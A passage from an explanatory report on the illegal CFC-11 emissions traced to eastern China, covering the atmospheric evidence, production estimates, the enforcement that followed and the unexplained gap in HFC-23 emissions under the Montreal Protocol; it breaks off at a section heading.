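Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, estimated China's emissions differently, using air samples from the Taiwanese coast. They filled 135 canisters there in the springs of 2014 to 2018, when the wind often blows from mainland China, and analysed them in England. The samples contained 226 to 272 ppt of CFC-11, on average 3% more than the air at Mauna Loa.

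The team used a transport model to trace where each sample's air had been. CFC-11 tended to be higher in samples with more air from a region the team called East China, with a correlation of about 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) For every other region, the correlation was below 0.3.

To estimate emissions, the team compared CFC-11 with other industrial gases in the same samples. If two gases come from the same places, the winds dilute them equally, so the ratio between them in a plume should match the ratio in which they were emitted:

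CFC-11 emissions = other gas's emissions × ratio in the plumes × ratio of molecular weights

Suppose a region emits 80 Gg of chloroform a year, and its plumes contain an extra 0.2 ppt of CFC-11 for every extra 1 ppt of chloroform. A CFC-11 molecule weighs about 1.15 times as much as a chloroform molecule, so the region's CFC-11 emissions are 80 × 0.2 × 1.15, or about 18 Gg a year.

Adcock and colleagues used four gases to make seven such estimates, which ranged from 12 to 27 Gg a year and averaged 19 ± 5 Gg for 2014–2018. Earlier studies had estimated emissions of about 12 Gg a year for 2008–2011, which implies that annual emissions rose by 7 ± 5 Gg.

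Rigby and colleagues found the same central figure, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Adcock and colleagues had no samples from before 2014, so their estimate of the rise depends on a comparison with other teams' results, obtained by other methods. Some of the estimates they combined cover all of China and others only the east. Four of the seven also rely on published emissions of chloroform or carbon tetrachloride that other researchers had calculated from measurements at Gosan, and in some cases Hateruma as well. An error in how the models simulate winds around Gosan could therefore affect both studies. The Taiwanese samples provide separate evidence that air from eastern China contained extra CFC-11, and that emissions in 2014–2018 were well above the roughly 5 Gg a year that earlier studies had projected for China from its records.

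### What share of the global rise?

Eastern China's share of the global rise depends on which global estimate is used. With data up to 2017, NOAA's network gave a global rise of 17 ± 3 Gg a year and AGAGE's gave 11 ± 3 Gg. Eastern China's rise of 7 Gg is 41% of the first figure and 64% of the second, close to the "at least" 40–60% that Rigby and colleagues published. They included "at least" because changes in the winds might have inflated the global estimates, in which case eastern China's share would be larger.

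| Rise in eastern China (Gg a year) | Global rise (Gg a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ± 3, Rigby and colleagues | 17 ± 3, NOAA data | 41% |
| 7 ± 3, Rigby and colleagues | 11 ± 3, AGAGE data | 64% |
| 7 ± 4, updated inversions | 13 ± 7, both networks, corrected for winds | 60 ± 40% |
| 7 ± 5, Adcock and colleagues | 14, average of three estimates | 52% (13–91%) |

Chipperfield and colleagues adopted a figure of 60 ± 40% for eastern China's share of the global rise. The margin is wide because the regional and global rises are each uncertain by more than half. At one standard deviation, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The region's share of the fall in emissions by 2019 was similar, at 60 ± 30%, which makes a share of the rise near 20% less likely.

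The rise in emissions from eastern China is much more certain than its share of the global increase. The rise matters more than the share for a treaty that bans production outright. But a government could not have learned from these figures whether fixing the problem in eastern China would be enough.

### Where did the rest come from?

If eastern China's share was 60%, someone else emitted an extra 5 Gg or so each year. Few regions have stations that could detect this. Chipperfield and colleagues collected the estimates that exist:

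| Region | Estimated CFC-11 emissions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 ± 0.7 Gg in 2014 | Fell between 2008 and 2014 |
| North-western Europe | About 2.2 Gg a year, 2008–2017 | Appears to have fallen, but no error estimate |
| Australia | About 0.3 Gg a year, 2004–2018 | No clear trend after 2010 |
| India | 1.7 Gg (0.8–3.1) in 2016 | Unknown, from one two-month aircraft survey |

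None of these regions shows a rise. The American estimates stop in 2014, but plumes measured there became smaller afterwards. India's emissions in 2016 were too low for it to have been a main source, although measurements from a single summer cannot show a trend. South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia are too far from any suitable station for a detailed estimate.

The unmonitored area includes most of China. In the Dialogue Earth article, team members write that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. A station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, had been measuring CFC-11 since before the rise, but local contamination made its data unusable from mid-2011. Measurements from inside the country can give national totals for other gases. For example, *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred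 through atmospheric observations* uses nine Chinese sites to estimate that the country's emissions of dichloromethane, a solvent, rose from 231 Gg in 2011 to 628 Gg in 2019.

Hu and colleagues looked for the missing emissions with data from much further away. They combined NOAA's regular measurements with samples from research aircraft, which had flown long surveys over the Pacific and Atlantic in 2009–2011, near the low point of global emissions, and again in 2016–2018, near the high point. The signal was weak so far from the sources, and extra CFC-11 over the Pacific rose by only 0.2–0.3 ppt on average between the two periods.

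With such a weak signal, the prior could easily have determined the answer, so the team ran 23 inversions, many with deliberately unrealistic priors. Some assumed that emissions from a single region, such as Europe or Africa, had risen or fallen by 20 Gg a year. Asia was the main source of the rise in every inversion, with a share of 86% (59–115%). The results for South America, Africa and Australia changed with the prior, but the growing difference between the hemispheres makes a large southern source unlikely.

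Within Asia, the best estimates attribute only 15% of the global rise to the region containing eastern China, 36% to western Asia and 35% to tropical Asia. None of these increases is statistically significant once all the errors are included, so they don't establish that most of the new emissions came from outside eastern China. The inversions also put the global rise at 29 Gg a year, about twice the figure from the global networks. Hu and colleagues found that this total depended on how they defined the background, but the regional shares did not. The aircraft data therefore make it likely that any remaining emissions came from Asia, but they don't identify a country. There may be no remaining emissions, since the estimate of 60 ± 40% for eastern China's share is compatible with it having caused the whole rise.

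### How precise is the location?

Inversions of this kind can resolve emissions over tens to hundreds of kilometres. That was enough to identify Shandong and Hebei, two provinces with about 175 million people between them, but not an industrial estate or a factory. The choice of provinces is less certain than the regional total, because the Taiwanese samples pointed to an area that includes Shandong but lies mostly south of Hebei.

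The measurements also do not show what kind of activity released the gas. Adcock and colleagues compared CFC-11 in their samples with simulated carbon monoxide from different parts of the economy. The CFC-11 matched carbon monoxide from farmers burning crop waste most closely, and matched that from homes, solvent use and industry only slightly less closely. All these activities take place in the same densely populated area between Shanghai and Beijing, so the comparison could not separate them.

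Coal burning is another possible explanation for the pattern, but it is unlikely to be a major source of CFC-11. In *Estimation of CFC-11 emissions from coal combustion in China*, Niu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue that burning coal releases some CFC-11, and that these emissions grew by about 74% between 2011–2012 and 2014–2017. However, the world was already burning large amounts of coal before industrial production of CFC-11 began, and Chipperfield and colleagues report no measurable CFC-11 in air from that time trapped in old polar snow.

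CFC-11 can escape in a different place from where it was made. Chemical plants have a financial reason to prevent leaks, because the gas is their product. Foam makers lose more of it. Adcock and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 25% escapes while foam is being made, with the lowest losses for refrigerators and other appliances and the highest for foam sprayed onto buildings. A plant could therefore have made the CFC-11 in a part of China that neither station could observe and sold it to foam makers in another province, hundreds of kilometres away. The inversion would then have shown emissions mainly where the foam makers worked.

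## How could emissions reveal production rather than leaks from old foam?

The Montreal Protocol bans producing CFC-11, but air measurements detect only its release. If lawfully produced CFC-11 had begun to leak faster from old foam, emissions could have risen without anyone breaking the treaty.

To test whether the emissions came from old foam, scientists calculated how fast the foam would have had to leak to explain them. They also looked for two other gases that escape when a plant makes CFC-11. Together with evidence from the foam trade, their results make new production by far the most likely source. The amount produced is much less certain, and published estimates differ by a factor of four.

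### Could old foam have leaked faster?

Emissions from the bank equal its size multiplied by the share that escapes each year, called the release fraction. Without new production, the bank can only shrink, so its emissions can rise only if the release fraction grows faster than the bank shrinks.

Montzka and colleagues started from an estimate that the bank held 1,420 Gg in 2008. Emissions over the next six years would have reduced it to about 1,095 Gg. The world emitted about 69 Gg in 2014, or 6.3% of that amount. The release fraction had been about 3.2% in 2002–2006, so old foam would have had to start leaking about twice as fast to explain the 2014 emissions. Most of the increase, from 4.2% to 6.3%, would have come between 2012 and 2014. They considered this improbable.

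The bank may have been larger than 1,420 Gg. As Chipperfield and colleagues report, Lickley and colleagues (2020) combined production records with atmospheric measurements and concluded that the world had made 13% more CFC-11 than the records showed. Their central estimate of the bank in 2008 was 2,063 Gg, with a 95% range of 1,417 to 2,666 Gg. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives lower release fractions, but they still jump:

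| Bank in 2008 | Release fraction needed in 2012 | Release fraction needed in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,420 Gg | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 2,063 Gg | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 2,666 Gg | 2.1% | 2.9% |

A larger bank therefore helps explain why emissions were high, but not why they rose. However large the bank was, the release fraction would have had to grow by about a third in two years to match these emissions. The winds exaggerated that jump, but average emissions corrected for the winds still rose 23% from 2008–2012 to 2014–2018. Lickley and colleagues likewise found that their larger bank could explain much of the CFC-11 entering the air, but not the increase after 2012.

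Demolition could raise the release fraction, because shredding or crushing foam breaks its bubbles. But a wave of demolition should have come first in developed countries, which used 94% of all reported CFC-11 and have the oldest foam. Emissions from the United States instead fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues also expected emissions from demolished buildings to be small and to grow slowly.

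The treaty's members asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of technical and industrial experts, to examine possible sources. The panel found no evidence of a change in foam disposal that could have released large quantities of CFC-11 (TEAP, 2019).

In China, old foam is an even less likely source. Researchers had estimated from reported consumption and assumed leak rates that the country's whole bank held 54 Gg in 2013. The regional inversions showed that eastern China alone emitted 56 ± 7 Gg from 2014 to 2017. Old foam could have supplied this only if nearly all the CFC-11 in the country had been in the east and escaped within four years.

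The 54 Gg estimate relies on government reports, so it could be too low. Eastern China was already emitting about 7 Gg a year in 2008–2012, which is a lot for a bank of that size. Either the records understated the bank or some unreported production had begun before 2012. But according to Chipperfield and colleagues, to explain the rise in emissions, even a much larger bank would have had to start releasing its gas about ten times as fast within five years.

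The location of the increase is also evidence against leaks from old foam. Insulated buildings and refrigerators are distributed roughly like the population, so a general increase in leaks should have raised emissions around Shanghai and in Jiangsu and Zhejiang as much as further north. In the inversions, the largest increase was in and around Shandong and Hebei. Inversions are less reliable for single provinces than for the whole region, so this is weaker evidence than the size of the bank.

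Scientists do not fully understand how the bank leaks. Tests on foam in use suggest that less than 1.5% of its CFC-11 escapes each year, but atmospheric measurements imply 3–4%, even in regions that have probably not put CFC-11 in foam for decades. TEAP suggested that shredding and crushing foam before disposal might explain some of the difference. This gap makes it hard to say what emissions should have been in any given year, but it does not explain a sudden rise, because it also exists in places where emissions were falling.

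Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 could also have produced some CFC-11 by accident, because they combine fluorine with similar raw materials. Montzka and colleagues expected the quantities to be fairly small and the plants to capture most or all of the CFC-11 for recycling or destruction.

### Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12

These arguments make old foam an unlikely source, but they work by elimination. More direct evidence of production came from the chemistry of making CFC-11. A plant reacts carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces one of its four chlorine atoms with fluorine:

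CCl<sub>4</sub> + HF → CCl<sub>3</sub>F (CFC-11) + HCl

If the reaction continues, fluorine replaces a second chlorine atom and the product is CFC-12:

CCl<sub>3</sub>F + HF → CCl<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub> (CFC-12) + HCl

A plant that makes CFC-11 can also leak some carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. If emissions of these gases change along with those of CFC-11, that suggests the CFC-11 is coming from a chemical plant rather than ageing insulation.

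In 2021 the groups that had traced CFC-11 to eastern China published inversions for all three gases, with data up to 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues give most of the results, in Gg a year:

| Gas | Before the rise | During the rise | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | 6.0 ± 1.4 (2011–2012) | 10.9 ± 2.0 (2014–2017) | 6.2 ± 1.4 (2018–2019) |
| CFC-12 | 3.0 ± 1.2 (2011–2012) | About 3 (until 2016) | 0.8 ± 0.9 (2017–2019) |
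| CFC-11 | 7.2 ± 1.5 (2008–2012) | About 14 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 (2019) |

Carbon tetrachloride rose and fell as expected if factories were making CFC-11 from it. The increase of 4.9 Gg a year is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The original 2019 study looked for an increase in CFC-12 emissions from eastern China and found none, and the new inversions agreed. But old refrigerators and air conditioners were running out of CFC-12, so emissions should have been falling. The groups suggested that CFC-12 leaking from CFC-11 production had offset the decline until 2016. This explanation depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast emissions from old equipment should have fallen.

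The drop after 2016 is harder to explain without production. Old equipment loses its gas gradually as owners repair and scrap it, so it is unlikely to stop leaking almost completely within a year or so.

The order in which emissions fell also suggests production. CFC-12 emissions declined after 2016, carbon tetrachloride emissions in about 2017, and CFC-11 emissions from 2018. A plant that stops making CFC-11 stops leaking the other two gases immediately, but foam makers can keep using CFC-11 they have in stock. A lag of one to two years is therefore plausible if production fell first. Faster leaks from old foam would not explain why emissions of the other two gases changed.

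The quantities of carbon tetrachloride fit less well. Chipperfield and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.3% and 5% of it escapes during CFC-11 production. At those rates, the world's entire unreported production would have released less than 6 Gg a year. The increase in carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China alone was 4.9 Gg, close to that maximum. The plants there may have been unusually leaky, or other sources may have grown at the same time. Many industrial processes release carbon tetrachloride, including the manufacture of other chlorinated chemicals.

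Global data are inconclusive. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from East Asia fell by about 5 Gg between 2016 and 2019, but global estimates show no matching decline. The two networks disagree about year-to-year changes in this gas, so a decline of that size might have gone undetected. Global CFC-12 emissions fell by 38 ± 15%, or roughly 13 Gg, between 2018 and 2019, but that drop was too large and too late for eastern China to have caused it. Lickley and colleagues found that CFC-12 emissions after 2012 were within the range they expected from old equipment.

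In the air samples from Taiwan, Adcock and colleagues found that CFC-11 tended to be higher when carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-141b were. Many foam makers had adopted HCFC-141b in place of CFC-11, so this would make sense if chemical plants and foam factories were both releasing CFC-11. However, CFC-11 also varied with chloroform, dichloromethane and HCFC-22, so the pattern may reflect only that many industries operate in the same part of China.

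### Evidence from the foam trade

TEAP considered who would want to buy new CFC-11. It ruled out most of the old uses because of cost. Hydrocarbons are much cheaper in spray cans, and dichloromethane is much cheaper for the soft foam in mattresses and furniture. The large machines that cool buildings, called chillers, rarely still ran on CFC-11, and the few that did were close to retirement and needed too little CFC-11 to justify making more.

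This left closed-cell foam, the rigid kind used for insulation. Its makers had a reason to go back to CFC-11. Many had switched to HCFC-141b, which also damages the ozone layer, though less. In 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions started to rise, developing countries began to phase out HCFC-141b, which became scarcer and more expensive. Foam makers could return to CFC-11 with the same equipment and only slight changes to the recipe.

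TEAP's foam specialists also found signs of a market for CFC-11. They obtained a copy of an offer to sell it for $2,200 a tonne and saw other offers on websites. These offers do not prove that any sales took place, and TEAP could not confirm how much CFC-11 the small firms and spray-foam contractors under most pressure had used. Some may have used it unknowingly, because foam makers often buy their ingredients ready mixed and a supplier can label the mixture falsely.

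The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated China's foam industry soon after the rise became public in 2018. In a later briefing to the treaty's members, EIA (2021) describes finding "massive illegal use of CFC-11" by Chinese makers of polyurethane foam, the main type of closed-cell foam. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* traces the emissions to illegal production as well as use, and notes that the treaty's compliance monitoring had missed both for years. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* also reports that investigations on the ground found widespread illegal production.

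This evidence is consistent with TEAP's conclusion about foam, which is based on costs and technical considerations. But finding CFC-11 at some companies does not show how much an entire industry used. Three years after the investigations, EIA still said the exact scale of the unexpected emissions was unknown.

The likely producers are harder to identify than the users. TEAP considered 22 ways of making CFC-11 and judged two most likely. One was to make low-grade CFC-11, good enough for foam, in a very small plant with minimal equipment. The other was to use a large existing plant that normally makes a refrigerant, either HCFC-22 or HFC-32. Governments told TEAP that they monitored HCFC-22 plants for compliance, so TEAP came to regard these plants as an unlikely source, but kept them on the list because they would be technically easy to convert.

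Very small plants would be hard to find, but making tens of thousands of tonnes a year would take many of them. TEAP thought they were probably not the only source if production was that large. It also checked the supply of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. In 2016, plants worldwide could have supplied up to 305 Gg beyond their existing commitments, more than twice the amount needed for TEAP's highest estimate of illegal production. Only China had enough spare capacity to supply large-scale production, but this does not show that Chinese plants made the CFC-11.

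### How much did they make?

Most CFC-11 in closed-cell foam stays there for years, so the amount produced must have been well above the extra amount emitted. A rough estimate comes from dividing one by the other:

production = excess emissions ÷ share lost early

The excess is the amount by which emissions exceeded what old foam and equipment would have released. The share lost early is the fraction of production that escapes while plants make the chemical and foam makers use it. For example, if the excess is 20 Gg a year and 40% of production is lost early, producers must have made 50 Gg a year. The other 30 Gg is added to the bank.

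In 2021, scientists from both networks corrected the global emissions history and used a similar method to estimate that production averaged 25–100 Gg a year between 2013 and 2018. The range is wide because neither the excess emissions nor the share of production lost early is well known.

Scientists calculate the excess by comparing emissions with a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without illegal production. The rise of 13 Gg a year understates the excess, because emissions should have been falling. Assuming the decline of 2002–2012 would otherwise have continued, the excess for 2014–2018 was 21 ± 3 Gg a year. Across all the baselines the scientists considered reasonable, it ranges from 17 to 37 Gg a year.

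TEAP's inventory, a bottom-up calculation, implies an even larger excess. It predicts that the release fraction would have dropped from 3.6% in 2010 to 1.4% in 2020, partly because TEAP assumed that chillers last 25 years, so nearly all were gone by about 2012. But chillers last about 30 years in Brazil and 40 in India. When the scientists assumed 35 years and raised the estimate of past production by 10%, the release fraction stayed near 3%, and the predicted emissions came close to the continued trend. The higher production estimate is questionable, since TEAP thought it unlikely that the world had made 13% more CFC-11 than reported. Chillers can't explain the rise in emissions, but their assumed lifetime greatly affects estimates of illegal production.

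The share lost early depends on how carefully people work. Chipperfield and colleagues cite a combined loss of 25–45% for making CFC-11 and putting it into insulating foam. The 2021 calculation allowed for losses of up to 10% at the chemical plant and 50% during foam making, in case illegal operators were careless. Simple division then gives the following production figures, in Gg a year:

| Excess emissions | 60% lost early | 40% lost early | 25% lost early |
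|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Gg, lowest baseline estimate | 28 | 43 | 68 |
| 21 Gg, earlier decline continues | 35 | 53 | 84 |
| 37 Gg, highest baseline estimate | 62 | 93 | 148 |

The more gas operators lose, the less production is needed to explain the same emissions. Careful operators could make several times as much CFC-11 as air measurements detect, because most of it would still be in the foam.

The highest figure in the table exceeds the published range. Simple division overstates production somewhat, because part of each year's excess comes from illegal foam made in earlier years. The scientists also considered very high figures less likely because all the developing countries together reported making only 47 Gg in 1997, their peak year.

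TEAP's most likely scenario requires 40–70 Gg of CFC-11 production a year from 2012 onwards. Even the lower end is close to the developing countries' reported peak. Producing this much would have used 45–120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride a year, depending on how much CFC-12 the plants also made. TEAP estimated that CFC-12 could have been 0–30% of their output, so the absence of a clear rise in CFC-12 does not rule out large-scale CFC-11 production.

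TEAP's experts later concluded that the violation had started much earlier. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, an overview of the case, gives their estimates:

| Period | Estimated undisclosed production |
|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 10–40 Gg a year |
| 2013–2018 | 40–70 Gg a year |
| 2019 | 15–40 Gg, including CFC-11 taken from stock |
| Total | 320–700 Gg |

If production began in 2007, it continued for about six years without a visible rise in global emissions. At an early loss of 40%, production of 10–40 Gg a year would have released 4–16 Gg a year. Emissions from the legal bank were falling at the same time, and nobody knew exactly how fast, so the extra gas could have slowed the decline without reversing it. Emissions in 2002–2012 would then already include some from illegal production, so continuing their trend would give too high a baseline for later years, and the true excess would be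 larger than 21 Gg a year.

The groups who ran the regional inversions estimated total unreported production in eastern China at 118 Gg between 2013 and 2018 (95% range 74–165 Gg). They combined their emission estimates for all three gases with TEAP's leak rates, and assumed that production began after 2012 and had stopped by 2019. Their central estimate averages about 20 Gg a year, well below TEAP's global estimate of 40–70 Gg a year. Producers elsewhere may have made the rest, but the two calculations use different assumptions, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure production outside the region.

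About 75 Gg of the 118 Gg was still in the bank in 2019. The Ozone Secretariat estimates the worldwide addition to the bank at about 300 Gg, while the two networks' 2021 calculation gives a range of 90 to 725 Gg. At a release fraction of 3%, an extra 300 Gg would leak about 9 Gg in the first year, even if nobody made any more CFC-11.

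## Did exposure bring compliance, for CFC-11 and for other gases?

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, soon after the discovery became public. Enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused much of the fall, although production in eastern China may have begun to decline earlier. Exposure has achieved less with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Governments reported about 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions for 2024, while air measurements imply about 14,000.

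### What governments did about CFC-11

When the treaty's members met in November 2018, they knew that CFC-11 emissions had risen, probably in eastern Asia. The study that traced much of the rise to eastern China came out six months later. In Decision XXX/3, the members asked their scientific panel for a report on the emissions, which became the 2021 review by Chipperfield and colleagues, and asked TEAP to investigate possible sources. They also asked every country, without singling any out, to make sure its own phase-out was holding and to tell the Secretariat about any possible breach that might have contributed to the rise.

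China acted before the regional study came out. Its government inspected companies in late 2018 and again in 2019, and announced stricter enforcement as part of a broad plan against illegal CFCs. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal CFC-11 production. The regional inversions imply far more, about 118 Gg in eastern China between 2013 and 2018.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Inspectors see what is on a site when they arrive, whereas the inversions cover six years. The producers had months of warning after the rise became public, and the very small plants that TEAP suspected would also be easy to dismantle or hide.

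The estimates from air measurements could be too high, but probably not by enough to explain why inspectors found so much less illegal production. Emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 Gg a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. Stopping production as small as the inspectors found could not have reduced emissions by that much.

The treaty's members do not appear to have formally found China, or any other country, in breach over CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues wrote of "non-compliance and unreported production since 2010", but they were a scientific panel, and their wording had no legal effect.

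A formal case would have been hard to build from the atmospheric evidence alone, because it showed where CFC-11 escaped but not where it was made. The best evidence of production inside China would have come from China's own inspectors. Since the limit was zero, even a small illegal plant could have put the country over it. But Article 1 subtracts what a country destroys from what it produces, so CFC-11 that the authorities seized and destroyed in the same year would not have counted.

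### How far did emissions fall?

In 2021, scientists from both measurement networks reported that global emissions had dropped by 18 ± 6 Gg in a single year, from about 70 Gg in 2018 to 52 Gg in 2019. That was close to the average of 56 Gg a year for 2008–2012, before the rise. The change was already visible in the concentration of CFC-11, before any calculation of emissions:

| Period | Yearly change in CFC-11 concentration |
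|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | −0.8% |
| 2014–2018 | −0.5% |
| 2017–2018 | −0.3% |
| 2018–2019 | −0.7% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2020 | −1.0% |

The last figure was the fastest decline both networks had recorded since regular measurements began in the 1970s. It was close to the rate scientists had projected if there were no unreported production.

The fall is better established than the rise. The estimated fall, 18 ± 6 Gg, is three times its standard error, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 0.1% chance that emissions did not fall. The corrected estimate of the rise, 13 ± 7 Gg, leaves about a 3% chance that emissions did not rise. The scientists adjusted both figures for the winds. Without that adjustment, emissions in 2019 would have appeared 21 Gg below the 2014–2018 average instead of 17 Gg.

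The COVID-19 pandemic cannot explain the fall in emissions. The CFC-11 concentration, the difference between the hemispheres and the emissions from eastern China had all returned to their earlier behaviour before the end of 2019, and the pandemic did not slow China's economy until late January 2020.

Emissions in 2019 were back to about the 2008–2012 average, but with full compliance they should have been lower, because emissions from the legal bank of old foam and equipment should have declined by then. The networks' scientists estimated that 2019 emissions were still 2–24 Gg above what that bank would have released. Chipperfield and colleagues, who also considered TEAP's lower forecast for the bank, give a range of 1–50 Gg.

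Some of this excess must have come from foam already made with illegal CFC-11. If 3% of the estimated 90–725 Gg added to the bank leaked each year, it would release about 3–22 Gg annually, which would cover nearly all of the networks' range. The measurements are therefore consistent with a complete stop in production, but they do not prove it. TEAP's experts thought that some undisclosed supply, from production or stock, continued in 2019.

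### Did exposure cause the fall?

The order of events suggests that exposure brought compliance for CFC-11. The rise in emissions became public in May 2018, and EIA's investigators found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers soon afterwards. China's inspections started later that year, and by 2019 emissions were close to their level before the rise. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres began to shrink in mid-2018, although that date is approximate because El Niño also affects the difference. The scientists who measured the fall in emissions thought stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, had probably caused it.

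Market conditions don't obviously explain such a sudden stop. Developing countries were still phasing out HCFC-141b in 2019, so foam makers should still have wanted cheap CFC-11 unless it had become riskier to buy or sell.

But emissions from eastern China of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which leak from chemical plants, had begun to fall by about 2017. This suggests that CFC-11 production there was already declining before May 2018. Montzka's team gave talks in 2016 and 2017, but these did not blame illegal production, so they are unlikely to have frightened anyone into stopping. An early decline would need another explanation, such as ordinary pollution inspections or producers having made more than they could sell.

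The evidence for an early decline is weaker than the evidence that CFC-11 emissions fell, because both of the other gases have other sources. Even if production did peak early, exposure may still have mattered. Foam makers could have kept using stored CFC-11 for years, until publicity and inspections made that risky.

Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions between 2014–2017 and 2019. If the central estimate is right, emissions also fell elsewhere at about the same time, which a worldwide scandal could explain more easily than a local change in one country's chemical industry. However, the uncertainty is wide enough that eastern China could account for nearly all of the fall.

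Exposure and the enforcement that followed probably account for much of the drop in CFC-11 emissions between 2018 and 2019. They worked mainly through publicity and a government's action on its own territory. The treaty's formal non-compliance procedure seems to have played little part.

### How much damage did the extra CFC-11 do?

Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that unreported production added 120–440 Gg to emissions between 2012 and 2019. They got the lower figure by assuming that emissions would otherwise have kept falling as they did from 2002 to 2012, and the higher one by comparing the measurements with TEAP's forecast for the bank.

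The panel used atmospheric models to work out the effect on ozone. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, where 100 units would form a layer 1 mm thick if all the gas were brought to the surface at 0 °C. The extra emissions will reduce the global average of about 300 units by less than 0.3 units, or 0.1%. Over Antarctica in September, when the ozone hole develops, the additional loss will be less than 2.5 units, or 1%.

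The models also show how much later ozone will return to its 1980 level, the usual benchmark for recovery. Globally, the delay is about three years for every 1,000 Gg of extra emissions:

delay ≈ 3 years × (extra emissions ÷ 1,000 Gg)

For 120–440 Gg, this gives 0.4–1.3 years. The delay for the Antarctic ozone hole is 0.5–3.1 years.

These figures leave out the illegal CFC-11 that is still in foam. If the bank grew by about 300 Gg, as the Ozone Secretariat estimates, and all of that extra gas eventually escapes, the same rule implies a further global delay of roughly 0.9 years. This estimate is rough because the gas will escape over decades. In models that use a mid-range estimate of unreported production, total releases from banked CFC-11 between 2025 and 2100 are 980 Gg (600–1,500 Gg), and owners and waste companies could prevent up to half of these through better disposal.

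If continued production had kept emissions at their average rate for 2002–2016, the stratosphere would have contained about 300 ppt more chlorine in 2100. The networks' scientists calculated that the extra chlorine will stay below 60 ppt if the fall in emissions lasts. Early detection therefore mattered more than one would guess from the small effect on today's ozone layer.

Nobody could have discovered the violation by watching the ozone layer, because the weather changes the ozone hole far more from year to year than the violation did. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, 27% below the 1990–2010 average. NOAA (2026) reports that the weather caused a greater loss in 2026, though long-term recovery is still on track. A 1% change due to CFC-11 would have been undetectable among swings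 of that size.

### HFC-23: a gap that remains

HFC-23 forms in plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as PTFE. The plants react chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms with fluorine:

CHCl<sub>3</sub> + 2HF → CHClF<sub>2</sub> (HCFC-22) + 2HCl

In a small part of the mixture, fluorine replaces the third chlorine atom as well:

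CHClF<sub>2</sub> + HF → CHF<sub>3</sub> (HFC-23) + HCl

HFC-23 contains no chlorine and does not harm the ozone layer, but it is a strong greenhouse gas. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, it causes 14,800 times as much warming over 100 years as the same mass of carbon dioxide and has an atmospheric lifetime of 222 years. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought hydrofluorocarbons under the Protocol. The amendment requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable and to report what their plants emit.

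HFC-23 should be an easier case for outcome-based verification than CFC-11. The obligation concerns emissions, so scientists can compare reported and measured emissions without inferring production. There is also no large bank of old HFC-23 in buildings to confuse the comparison.

TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) gives the latest figures:

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Formed in HCFC and HFC plants, as reported for 2024 | 23,809 |
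| Emitted from those plants, as reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500–2,500 |
| Total emissions derived from air measurements, 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The measured total comes from the treaty's 2026 scientific assessment. NOAA says the executive summary is out and the full report is due at the end of the year. Reported emissions and other known sources of HFC-23 add up to about 1,500–3,500 tonnes, which leaves on the order of 10,000 tonnes unaccounted for. Over 100 years, 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 causes as much warming as about 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

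TEAP looked for innocent explanations for the gap. The uncertainty in the atmospheric estimate is only about a tenth of the gap. The largest additional source with a published estimate is the heating of HCFC-22 to make the ingredients of fluorinated plastics, which might release 100–1,000 tonnes a year. Other fluorochemical manufacture adds about 70 tonnes, and using HFC-23 as a feedstock adds about 26. Newer refrigerants form less than about 200 tonnes of HFC-23 when they break down in the air. TEAP found no significant new source since 2015 and concluded that the known sources together could not explain the gap.

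That leaves the possibility that the reports are incomplete, a question TEAP itself raises. According to the reports, plants release only about 4% of the HFC-23 they make and capture or destroy nearly all the rest. To explain another 10,000 tonnes, they would have to release a further 42% of reported production. They might also be making more HFC-23 than governments report, or there might be an unidentified source.

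The reports are too limited for outsiders to decide between these explanations. Countries must report how much HFC-23 their plants emit, but reporting how much the plants make is voluntary, and the Secretariat does not publish that figure for individual countries. TEAP also lacks enough detail to be confident that all countries calculate emissions in the same way. Their results differ widely:

| Reported HFC-23 emissions, 2024 | Tonnes | Plants | Average per plant |
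|---|---|---|---|
| China | 937.8 | 23 | 41 tonnes |
| United States | 56.7 | 10 | 5.7 tonnes |
| European Union | 1.5 | 4 | 0.4 tonnes |

Argentina, India and South Korea reported no emissions. Some of the variation may reflect different equipment or products, since the plant counts include factories that make chemicals other than HCFC-22. TEAP's chemical specialists could not fully explain the variation. A high figure might mean that a country controls its emissions badly or that it measures them more honestly than other countries do.

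### Where does the unreported HFC-23 come from?

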